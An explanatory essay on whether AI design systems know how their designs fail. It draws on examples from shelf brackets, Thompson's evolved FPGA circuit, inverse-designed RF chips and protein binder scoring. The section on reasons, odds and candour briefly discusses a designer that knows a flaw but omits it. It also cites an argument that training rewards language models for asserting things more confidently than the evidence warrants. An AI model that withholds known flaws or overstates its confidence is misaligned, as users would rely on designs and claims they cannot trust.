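# Whether an AI that invents a design knows how that design can fail

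## What it means to know how a design can fail

Computer programs now design circuits, software, proteins and structural parts, and many of the results work. A program that produces a working design may or may not know how that design can fail. This matters to the people who use the design, because a bench test covers only a few of the situations in which they will use it. Here, a *designer* is any system that produces a design, such as an evolutionary search, which varies candidates at random and keeps the better ones; an optimiser, which adjusts numbers to raise a score; or a language model, which writes text and code.

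Suppose a plastic shelf bracket has to carry 20 kilograms, and it passes the designer's only test, which is to hold that load on a brick wall at 20 °C for a day. On a soft plaster wall, the same load pulls the screws out. On brick above a radiator, the plastic creeps, meaning it stretches slowly under a steady load, and after some weeks the books slide off. The test result was still correct, because the bracket does work on brick in a cool room.

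### The failure region

Write *d* for a design, *c* for the conditions it meets and *f(d, c)* for its performance under those conditions. For the bracket, *c* bundles together the wall, the temperature and the length of time, and *f* is the number of kilograms the bracket can carry. If the requirement is *r*, the failure region of the design is the set of conditions where performance falls short of it:

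F(d) = { c : f(d, c) < r }

When *r* is 20 kilograms, the bracket's failure region includes soft plaster but not cool brick. Failure behaviour means this region together with what happens inside it. If the screws tear out of plaster, the shelf drops at once, while a creeping bracket sags for weeks and gives its owner some warning. These are two failure modes, and a person choosing where to hang the shelf would want to know about both.

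Reliability engineers work with the same object. In *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026) define a system's failure set as the region of inputs where a performance function does not clear a threshold, then ask how likely random inputs are to fall in that region. Structural engineers call the function that marks the region's border a limit-state function. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) lists excessive stress, too much displacement and loss of load-carrying capacity among the cases this function can represent.

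Knowledge of such a region can be more or less complete. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Someone who recognizes that the bracket can fail in soft plaster has done the first. Judging whether soft plaster or heat will bring down more shelves requires knowledge of people's houses as well as of brackets.

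When failures are rare, testing alone reveals little about how a design can fail. If one installation in a thousand falls in the failure region, a hundred trials drawn at random from real installations will all succeed about 90 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.905). Breaz and colleagues estimate that at about this level of rarity, plain random sampling can start to require too many samples to be practical. The bracket's designer learned even less from its test, which did not sample real walls at all.

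Let *T* be the set of conditions under which the designer tested its candidates. A design counts as working if *f(d, c)* reaches *r* for every *c* in *T*, and a designer that sees only pass or fail on *T* can select for nothing else. A steel bracket and a plastic one both pass on cool brick, so repeating that test can't distinguish them, even though their failure regions differ. Scores that record a margin can help a little, since a bracket that carries less at 25 °C than at 20 °C suggests it may fail at higher temperatures. Otherwise the designer has to learn that plastic creeps from another source, such as a physical model, books about plastics or further experiments. Knowing how a design fails therefore requires correct answers about conditions outside *T*, which a designer doesn't need in order to produce a design that works on *T*.

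### Four grades of failure knowledge

A designer can have that knowledge in a weaker or a stronger form, depending on how much help it needs and on what it does with the result. Four grades are worth keeping apart:

1. Answering when asked. Someone asks whether the bracket will hold above a radiator, and the designer correctly answers that it will not.
2. Finding the flaw in an open review. Someone asks what could go wrong with the bracket, with no hint about heat, and creep turns up in the reply.
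3. Mentioning the flaw unprompted. The designer delivers the bracket with a note that it suits solid walls in cool rooms.
4. Acting on the flaw. The designer switches to steel, or withholds the design because no bracket of the kind requested can do the job.

The question about the radiator makes the flaw easier to find because it already includes the condition under which the bracket fails. In an open review, the designer has to search a large space of possible conditions for itself. *Recognition* means stating a flaw, with or without a prompt. *Rejection* means withholding the result, or marking the task as unsolvable, because of the flaw. A designer can recognize a flaw without rejecting the design.

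A designer can meet a higher item on this list without meeting the lower ones. For example, a designer that uses steel and long anchors for every bracket will avoid creep and pull-out, but may be unable to answer a question about either correctly. To find out whether it chooses steel from knowledge or from habit, a tester would have to give it a job for which plastic is fine and steel is too heavy, and see whether its choice changes.

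The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) discussed a version of this problem in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, where he argued that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing truths about it. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. Teaching the opponent another truth about when to apply the maxims would not help, because the opponent would then have to know how to apply that one, and so on without end. Ryle ends by contrasting the "museum-possession" of knowledge with its "workshop-possession". For example, a man may be able to recite a table of road distances but unable to work out from it a distance that the table leaves out. Similarly, a designer that answers the radiator question correctly but then supplies a plastic bracket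 for the wall above a radiator has only museum-possession of its knowledge of creep.

Ryle's text does not support classing the ability to produce a design as knowing how and knowledge of its possible failures as knowing that. He distinguishes skill from drill. A circus seal performs its trick perfectly out of habit, whereas a recruit who has learned to shoot can judge his own performance and has learned what mistakes are and how to correct them. By that standard, a designer that produces good brackets but cannot recognize a bad one lacks part of the know-how. Philosophers also dispute the distinction itself. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether these are two types of knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that recent epistemologists have misappropriated Ryle. A tester can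 measure each of the four grades separately, whether or not they are different kinds of knowledge.

### Reasons, odds and candour

Knowing why a designer chose a design is easily mistaken for knowing how it can fail. A designer may have chosen plastic for a bracket because it scored best on cost. Someone can know that history without knowing that the bracket creeps, or slowly deforms under load, at 60 °C. A stranger who knows none of the history can establish that it creeps by using a weight and a heater.

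People are themselves unreliable about how they reached their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, such as a stocking's knit or sheerness, rather than by recalling the actual causes. In a further experiment that fits this account, by Nisbett and Bellows, participants rated a job applicant and then reported how various facts about her had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had seen only a summary of those facts. Nisbett and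 Wilson concluded that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

Later work has narrowed the finding. Nisbett and Wilson granted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking case concerns the psychological causes of a decision rather than the process of deciding. The best contrary evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights that a statistical model inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. They were also more accurate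 than observers who had seen all their choices. So people often do know how they chose. But the 1977 work still shows that a fluent and sensible reason may not have influenced the choice, which seems a fair warning for machines too. Either way, the shopper's account of her choice is a poor guide to the stockings, because she can be wrong about why she picked the right-most pair and still correctly predict that it will ladder within a week.

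Knowing the odds that one's designs will work is another kind of knowledge. A designer might correctly estimate that nine in ten of its brackets will hold, which helps in deciding how many to inspect. A coding agent's estimate that its own patch works is similar. But a designer could base such an estimate on its track record without understanding the physics or identifying heat or plaster as a possible cause of failure. Some evidence suggests that language models partly have this kind of self-knowledge. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites 2022 work in which Kadavath and colleagues found that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right. It also cites a 2025 result by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models' reported degrees of belief violate basic axioms of probability.

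Candour is the hardest of the three to separate, because the grades also reflect it. A designer that delivers the bracket without a warning may lack the knowledge, or may have it and leave it out. We can tell by comparing its answers with and without a hint. If the same designer answers correctly once someone mentions radiators, its silence was not due to ignorance about them, though it may have failed to think of them. A designer can also claim more than it knows. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training can reward a language model for asserting things more confidently than it has grounds to, and that the force of a statement should match the evidence behind it. Saying that the bracket "holds 20 kilograms" without mentioning the wall is an overstatement of this kind. A long list of generic warnings is hardly better, because it sounds frank but may reflect no knowledge of this bracket.

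### Language models and the word "knows"

Much of the evidence on whether an AI knows how a design can fail concerns language models. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how training shapes these probabilities. An algorithm first adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the model, so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Later stages adjust the same weights using model replies and human preferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a training method that rewards correct results in areas such as mathematics and code. Companies deploy the model within a larger system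 that may let it search documents, run programs and read the results.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. Without a chain of thought, a model answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A model that uses a chain of thought goes through the clues, considers a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Writing the steps down helps because each step becomes part of the input for the next. But the text can leave out whatever determined the answer, so it may not describe how the model reached it.

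Some writers object that "know" is the wrong verb for any of this. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the classic version of the objection. A model asked which country lies south of Rwanda may answer "Burundi", but it has computed which words are likely to follow the question, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but notes that nobody literally thinks an encyclopedia knows anything. On this view, a model that writes "plastic creeps when hot" about the bracket would merely be reproducing a common sentence.

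The dispute is still open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers have coined terms such as "instrumental knowledge" to avoid the comparison with people, and that others reply that language models know nothing in the human sense. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite side and treats it as a misconception that a simple training objective rules out anything as complex as cognition. Shanahan's argument also leaves the question open for some systems, because he aims it at the bare model and at simple chat systems, which he says have nothing outside the text against which to check their words. A system that runs a load simulation on its bracket and reads the result has at least something outside the text to check against.

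Much of the question of failure, though, can be addressed without settling what knowledge is. *The Polite Liar* assesses a model's statements as claims to knowledge without crediting the model with mental states, and Lin likewise separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the human, experiential kind. The functional reading must still exclude luck. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) notes that a lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge even if knowledge is defined simply as true belief, because a guess is not a belief and beliefs have to cohere. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose criteria *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* takes up, require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before anyone attributes a belief to a model, so a single verbal report is not enough.

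In practice this means asking many related questions and checking that the answers change where the truth changes. Take two materials, two walls and two temperatures, and suppose the facts are these:

| Bracket and wall | At 20 °C | At 60 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic on brick | holds (the tested case) | fails by creep |
| Steel on brick | holds | holds |
| Plastic on soft plaster | fails by pull-out | fails by pull-out |
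| Steel on soft plaster | fails by pull-out | fails by pull-out |

A designer that always predicts failure is right in five of the eight cases. A designer that knows only the rule "beware of heat" predicts failure at 60 °C and success at 20 °C, and is also right in five. Both would have correctly answered the single question about a plastic bracket above a radiator. Only a designer whose answers depend on material, wall and temperature together gets all eight right. An encyclopedia doesn't do this, because its article on creep is the same for every bracket. The steel bracket on warm brick holds even though the heat rule predicts failure, so a test of failure knowledge needs designs that hold as well as designs that break.

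## An evolved circuit that worked reliably only near the temperatures it was tested at

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit, testing every candidate on a real chip. The search had no theory of electronics, no library of earlier designs and no language. The circuit it produced worked very well, but Thompson did not know how. In *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a New Scientist article about the work, Davidson (1997) remarks that Thompson couldn't ask the designer "because there wasn't one". Even if the search counts as the designer, it had no way to explain the circuit.

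### How the search produced the circuit

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in an on-chip memory. Writing new bits to the memory turns the chip into a different circuit. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes using a 10 by 10 corner of a chip with 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a simple logical function and pass signals on. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, configured the circuit.

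The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no components outside the chip and no clock, which would have made the task easy by letting the circuit time each wave. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone takes a millisecond, and many people thought a hundred cells could not tell the tones apart.

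The search was a genetic algorithm, which began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound into it, five of each tone in random order. An instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If *i*ₜ is the reading for burst *t*, the fitness score was, apart from a constant factor:

fitness ∝ | k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts) |

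A circuit scored well if its average output differed between the two tones, regardless of which tone produced the higher output. Thompson made the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ almost equal, adjusting them so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero, because the search got stuck on such circuits when the constants were equal. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring of the better-ranked strings, with some mixing between parents and an average of 2.7 random bit changes each.

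At first, the best candidate put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one roughly copied the input tone. Thompson wrote that the output waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and he chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run took two to three weeks, at five seconds per candidate, while he worked on another project.

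### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which parts of the circuit contributed to its behavior, Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output. About half of the cells and wires were not on any of these paths, so he removed them from the diagram.

He then tested the cells themselves. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and ran a longer version of the fitness test. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp on and tried another. Some cells had so little influence that the test did not detect the effect of clamping any one of them, but clamping them all made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson checked those cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. He was left with 32 cells that he could not clamp without making the circuit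 worse.

Several of the 32 cells were missing from the pruned diagram because no path connected them to the output, yet clamping one of them badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. He and Paul Layzell later found that the cells lay on or beside wires whose signal delays were critical, and that changing those delays in a simulation had a similar effect to clamping the cells.

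Digital designers don't normally have to think about a gate's physical behavior. They treat a logic gate as a device that outputs 0 or 1, and they follow rules that keep this picture accurate. Physically, a gate is a group of transistors that amplifies strongly, and gates connected in ways the rules forbid can behave in many other ways. The search had no access to these rules and kept any arrangement that raised the score, including ones that relied on effects absent from the chip's logic diagram.

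### Heat, location and other chips

During the search, the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that ten-degree range. The search had scored the circuit on only two tones, but at 31.2 °C its output was steadily high for every frequency Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for every one he tried below 1.6 kHz.

He then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone, which should have been a steady 5 volts, dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone, which should have been 0, jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the physical behaviour of its components, whose resistance, capacitance and delay vary with temperature.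 Heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, and errors began once the shift exceeded the circuit's margin.

These failures were mild. The measurements show only that they began somewhere between about 36 and 43 °C on the warm side and between about 23.5 and 26 °C on the cool side.

A circuit that depends on the fine electrical detail of particular cells should also do worse on other cells. Thompson tested this by loading the final population into a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance.

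Thompson's original paper reports no test of the circuit on a second chip. In it he asks whether the circuit would work on another chip of the same type, but answers only indirectly, by moving it within the first one. When he later tried a second chip, the circuit performed worse. In their review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley also call the design "not portable", either to a different chip or to a different area of the same one. Popular accounts often say that the circuit failed on other chips, which has some basis but overstates the recorded loss of performance.

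The dead circuits come from a later experiment on a different design, reported in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021). Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter evolved an oscillator, a circuit that puts out regular pulses, on a modern FPGA. They first showed that supposedly identical chips differ, with the same simple hand-made oscillator running at 9.37 MHz on one chip and 9.91 MHz on another. When they copied the evolved oscillator to three other chips, two gave no output and the third ran at the wrong frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and a refrigerated chip produced its normal output only after warming up for several minutes. This oscillator was unsteady even at room temperature, sometimes missing its target by 100 Hz, so it may have been more fragile than Thompson's circuit.

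### Why the circuit was robust only where it was scored

The search, like the designer of the shelf bracket, could select only for what its test covered. The temperature in Thompson's laboratory happened to drift across ten degrees during the run, so the search tended to reject circuits that couldn't cope with that drift, but it never rejected one for failing at 43 °C. Thompson comments that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

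The circuit handled many frequencies that the search never tried, so the claim that an evolved design is robust only over the conditions it was scored on is too strong if taken literally. A design can also work in untested conditions because the physics happens to allow it, but the search does nothing to ensure this.

Hardware faults are a partial exception. Gordon and Bentley describe Thompson's argument that evolutionary searches tend to settle on designs whose close variants also score well, so a design should tolerate a fault that has the same effect as a mutation. Thompson had evolved a robot controller in which a stuck memory bit was equivalent to a mutated one. It was quite robust to such faults, though he had no comparable controllers made by other methods to test it against. The exception is only partial because the search had been scoring mutated designs all along.

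Varied scoring conditions don't always help either. Gordon and Bentley report that Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers, scoring it on only some of the possible inputs. The circuits did not get the remaining products right, even when the search used a new random set of inputs in every generation. Each entry in a multiplication table has to be right separately. Varying the temperature probably helps more, since a circuit that works at 20 °C and at 40 °C has a fair chance of working at 30 °C.

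### Scoring candidates under more conditions

To address this problem, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips and scoring its performance across the whole set. The chips would come from separate manufacturing batches, and he would hold them at different temperatures with small electric heat pumps and vary their supply voltages. Because the chips would run in parallel, this would not slow the search. He warned that success was uncertain, since no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

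Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried a version of this plan using a test rig he called the Evolvatron. According to Gordon and Bentley, he first listed the factors that affected the tone circuit, among them temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and position on the chip. He then let the old population evolve further on five chips kept at the extremes of the ranges he had chosen. Some robustness emerged in four of five cases.

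Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, repeated the tone task under a similar range of conditions and added an optional 6 MHz clock signal, which the evolved circuit used. Gordon and Bentley report that when Thompson and Layzell ran the design in a digital simulator, it behaved exactly like the real circuit. The first tone circuit had never worked in simulation. The new design was digital even though the scoring did not require it, and a digital design is one good way to keep a circuit working across different chips and temperatures. It was still odd by human standards, full of transient signals.

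Another approach is to let the circuit fail and then evolve it again. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes hardware that could redesign its own circuits in place during space missions, where temperatures may fall below −220 °C or rise above 470 °C. Such a system needs to detect a drop in performance, but it doesn't need to predict when the drop will happen.

### Whether robustness amounts to knowing the limits

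A circuit evolved at several temperatures has different bits from one evolved at a single temperature, because temperature affects how the circuit works. The design therefore carries information about heat, and its robustness could arguably be called a kind of knowledge. But nobody can tell from the bits whether the circuit will fail at 45 °C or at 90 °C, and the search data doesn't show it either. The search stores only strings and scores, with no variable for temperature and no representation of a neighbouring cell, so it lacks even the weakest form of failure knowledge, the ability to give a correct answer when asked.

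In the proposed test with ten chips, the ten results for each candidate would show roughly where it works and where it doesn't. The search combines them into one score, which is enough to rank the candidates. The final circuit may be thoroughly robust, but unless a person saves the separate results, the information about where it works is lost.

At every stage of this work, people supplied the knowledge of how a circuit could fail. Thompson heated the first circuit because he knew that electronic components change with temperature. He used what he learned from its failures to choose which conditions to include in the later scoring, and the search then produced a sturdier design.

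He and Layzell also showed that an investigator can learn about a circuit's failures without fully understanding how it works. They spent months on the original tone circuit and never identified the physical effect central to its timing. But they did settle the worry that the circuit might run properly for a long time and then suddenly malfunction, which a five-second test could not have caught. They found that the circuit returns to the same fixed state during every cycle of the input, so problems are very unlikely to build up over time.

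Another reason the clocked circuit of 2000 was easier to investigate is that the simulator reproduced its behaviour, so an engineer could look for some of its failures on a computer before building anything. The search that produced it had no more information about how its design could fail than the earlier search had.

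## Wireless chips and proteins designed backwards from a specification

Thompson's search tried every candidate circuit on a real chip. Inverse design replaces most of those trials with predictions. An engineer specifies how a component should respond, and a program searches for a shape that will respond that way, usually using a neural network trained on simulations to predict how different shapes respond. Unlike the evolutionary search, this kind of program can predict some things about how its designs fail. But its predictions tend to be too optimistic about the design it chooses, for a statistical reason that applies to proteins as much as to chips.

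### From a wanted response to a layout

A wireless chip contains patterns of metal that carry, filter and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers usually start from a familiar template and adjust its dimensions. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this limits the designs an engineer can reach. Their team, from Princeton University and IIT Madras in India, lets a program draw arbitrary shapes instead.

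The specification for such a part is a set of S-parameters. *S*₂₁, for example, compares the wave that leaves port 2 with the wave that enters port 1, at a given frequency. If |*S*₂₁|² is 0.5 at 30 GHz, half the power sent into port 1 comes out of port 2. In outline, a typical inverse design then goes like this:

1. Divide the metal surface into pixels, each either metal or empty. A grid of 16 by 16 pixels already allows 2²⁵⁶ layouts, or about 10⁷⁷.
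2. Generate a large sample of layouts and compute the S-parameters of each with a full-wave simulator, which solves the equations of electromagnetism for the whole structure.
3. Train a neural network on these pairs until it can predict the response of a layout it has not seen. The network is now a surrogate model, a fast stand-in for the simulator.
4. Search for the layout whose predicted response comes closest to the specification.
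5. Simulate the winner in full, then fabricate it and measure it.

The surrogate makes the search practical. According to *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026), methods that simulate every candidate are slow, whereas a neural network can potentially predict a response orders of magnitude faster than full-wave simulation. The search often uses a genetic algorithm, as Thompson's did.

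Some designers avoid the search by chaining two neural networks together. Gupta, Karahan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Tandem Neural Network based Design of Multi-band Antennas* and obtained antenna designs in under a second. In the usual tandem arrangement, the first network turns a wanted response into a layout, the second predicts that layout's response, and training adjusts the first until the prediction matches the request. Training a single network to turn responses into layouts works badly because many different layouts have nearly the same response, so the examples contradict one another. The tandem only has to find one layout that works, but it learns what works from the second network, including that network's mistakes.

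Karahan and colleagues' method takes minutes, and they used it to design complete broadband circuits as well as single metal structures. Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton professor who led the work, has said that people cannot really understand the layouts and that some of the elements the method generates do not work.

The approach has spread since. *K-TRAIL* (2026) describes a related method that uses a simulator to guide circuit generation, and its bibliography lists two later papers by Sengupta's group. One, from 2025, combines inverse design with reinforcement learning to make power amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz. The other, from 2026, covers low-noise amplifiers and lets the user choose a style anywhere from classical to non-intuitive, which may help with Sengupta's complaint about legibility.

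Other groups have built hardware too. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes a Doherty amplifier, a type meant to stay efficient below full power, with a pixelated network at its output. The fabricated prototype had a measured peak efficiency of 51 to 63 per cent between 1.9 and 2.5 GHz, and 48 to 54 per cent at a quarter of full power. These measurements show that the amplifier works on the bench, but judging how far to trust the surrogate model would require comparing predictions with measurements for many designs, including ones the search would have rejected.

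### Questions the surrogate can answer

Unlike Thompson's search, a trained surrogate can predict how a finished layout will respond at a frequency outside the specification. The prediction will probably be about right if the training simulations covered that frequency, so an engineer can map part of the design's failure region without building anything. The 2026 diffusion method also takes the electrical properties of the board material as an input, so it has at least some information about how the right layout depends on the board. Within these limits, the AI designer has the weakest grade of failure knowledge, which is the ability to answer correctly when asked.

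The network cannot predict how a design will behave under conditions its training simulations left out. If every simulation assumed room temperature and perfectly cut metal, the network has no input for heat or for a line that comes out a micrometre too thin, so nobody can use it to check their effects. The same is true of ageing. The network will also return a confident-looking curve for a layout quite unlike any in its training set, and nothing in the curve shows that the layout is unfamiliar.

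Engineers can widen the range by simulating each training layout several times with slightly different edges, so that the search can select layouts that tolerate the differences. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes inverse-designed devices that still perform well under small manufacturing variations.

An engineer who has drawn a resonator from a template knows which length sets its frequency, and can work out on paper what happens if the factory makes it too short. People cannot read a layout that looks like a grid of random pixels, so the engineer has to run the simulation again to find the effect of a manufacturing error.

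### Why the search overrates its winner

Suppose the search compares *n* layouts that are in truth equally good, with quality μ, and that the surrogate predicts for layout *i*

yᵢ = μ + s zᵢ

where *s* is the standard deviation of its errors and the *zᵢ* are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The predictions are correct on average. But the search keeps the layout with the highest *y*, and since the layouts don't differ, that is simply the one with the largest error in its favour.

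That error grows with the number of layouts compared. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below *x*, the chance that all *n* draws do is Φ(x)ⁿ. This reaches one half at *x* = 2.46 for 100 layouts and at *x* = 3.81 for 10,000, which are the medians of the largest draw. The averages are slightly higher, so the surrogate overrates its winner by an average of about 2.5*s* among 100 layouts and 3.9*s* among 10,000.

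If every amplifier has a true efficiency of 50 per cent and the requirement is 54 per cent, they all fail. But a search that compares 10,000 of them using a surrogate with an *s* of 2 percentage points will typically select one with a predicted efficiency of nearly 58 per cent, which appears to meet the requirement comfortably.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. This decision analysis paper showed that a firm that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if its estimates have no bias. In the paper's simplest example, three projects are all worth zero and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of one. The project with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

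Real candidates do differ, and this softens the effect. If their true qualities are also normally distributed, with standard deviation *t*, the expected overrating is

mₙ s² / √(s² + t²)

where *mₙ* is the average maximum of *n* standard normal draws. When *t* is large compared with *s*, a design mostly reaches the top by being good, and the term becomes small. When *t* equals *s*, luck and merit contribute equally:

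| Candidates compared | Overrating if all are equally good | Overrating if quality varies as much as the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 0.60*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 1.09*s* |
| 100 | 2.51*s* | 1.77*s* |
| 10,000 | 3.85*s* | 2.72*s* |

Smith and Winkler also found that disappointment shrinks as the alternatives differ more in value. The numbers they first published for this were wrong because of an error in their simulation, but the pattern held in the corrected numbers (Smith and Winkler 2007).

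Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for chips, and it can fail in either direction. Two layouts that differ by one pixel will share most of their error, so 10,000 near-copies count as far fewer independent candidates. But a genetic algorithm breeds new candidates from those with high predictions rather than drawing them at random, so it can move step by step into a region of the design space where the surrogate is badly wrong. The errors there may be much larger than the *s* that engineers measured on ordinary layouts.

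### Correcting for the selection

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to make the estimates conservative. In the normal model, the best estimate of a design's true quality, given its prediction *y*, is

μ + (y − μ) t² / (s² + t²)

so a prediction far above the average should move a good part of the way back. Let the amplifiers now average 50 per cent, with *s* and *t* both 2 points. The winner among 10,000 will have a predicted efficiency of about 61 per cent and a true one of about 55.5. The search has found an unusually good amplifier, and the surrogate has still overstated its advantage by a factor of two. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recalls that its author's own paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates quantities like μ and *t* from the data.

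If every candidate has the same *s*, this correction changes the performance the engineer should expect but not which design ranks first. It changes the choice only when the surrogate's predictions are less certain for some layouts than for others, because strange layouts then lose more of their apparent advantage. To apply the correction, the engineer also has to know *s* in the region where the search ended.

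An ensemble, which averages several surrogates, reduces the error itself. Averaging four predictors with independent errors halves the error. But predictors trained on the same simulations tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging four of them only reduces *s* to 0.79*s*.

The most direct remedy is to run a full simulation of the winning layout. The simulator's error is unrelated to whatever made the surrogate score that layout highly, so selection doesn't inflate the new figure, and checking one layout takes little computing time. If the engineer simulates the best 50 and picks the highest result, selection inflates the result again, but only on the scale of the simulator's own smaller errors. A full simulation also cannot correct for anything the simulator leaves out. If it assumes room temperature, the winning layout may still fail in the heat.

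### Testing the scores on proteins

Protein designers face the same problem without an accurate simulator, but their laboratories can test hundreds of designs at once. A common task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen spot on a target protein. One program proposes a three-dimensional shape, and another finds a chain of amino acids that should fold into it. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold then predicts how the binder and target fit together and gives confidence scores for the prediction. Designers order the high-scoring proteins for testing. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) describes how the scores can also guide the search itself, which gives them the same role as the surrogate in chip design.

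In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that a general-purpose language model could do the first step by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes for five targets, while specialised models supplied sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested bound, or 10.9 per cent. The number of binders per target ranged from 1 to 18. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised shape generator, reported higher rates, but notes that rates depend on how strictly designers filter candidates beforehand and what counts as binding.

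The selection step was meant to pick promising proteins, but 287 of those it passed failed. The scores may still be useful, since the rejected candidates might have done even worse. Finding out requires comparing the scores of designs that worked with those of designs that didn't.

*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* compared computed scores with lab results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets. The most useful scores assess the surface where the two proteins touch, but how well they work varies by target. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, compared predictors on 3,532 designs from the same collection, 391 of which had bound. They were compared by average precision, on which a random ordering would score about 0.11, the hit rate, and a perfect one would score 1. AlphaFold3 scored 0.55 and an ensemble of three newer predictors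 scored 0.66, both well above random.

The scores are less informative in other cases. In *Overconfident*, Harman and Murakowska cite a public competition to design binders for the protein EGFR, in which a widely used score had an AUROC of 0.64. This means it ranked a random binder above a random non-binder 64 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Their company's measurements suggest that high scores are a poor guide to which designs bind most tightly, but that low scores are good for weeding out failures. They argue that the solution is large sets of affinity data, which their company produces. *AI-enabled discovery and biochemical optimization of minibinders targeting cancer cell-surface proteins* found a clear correlation between better scores and laboratory success for its three related targets, so the scores' usefulness depends on the target.

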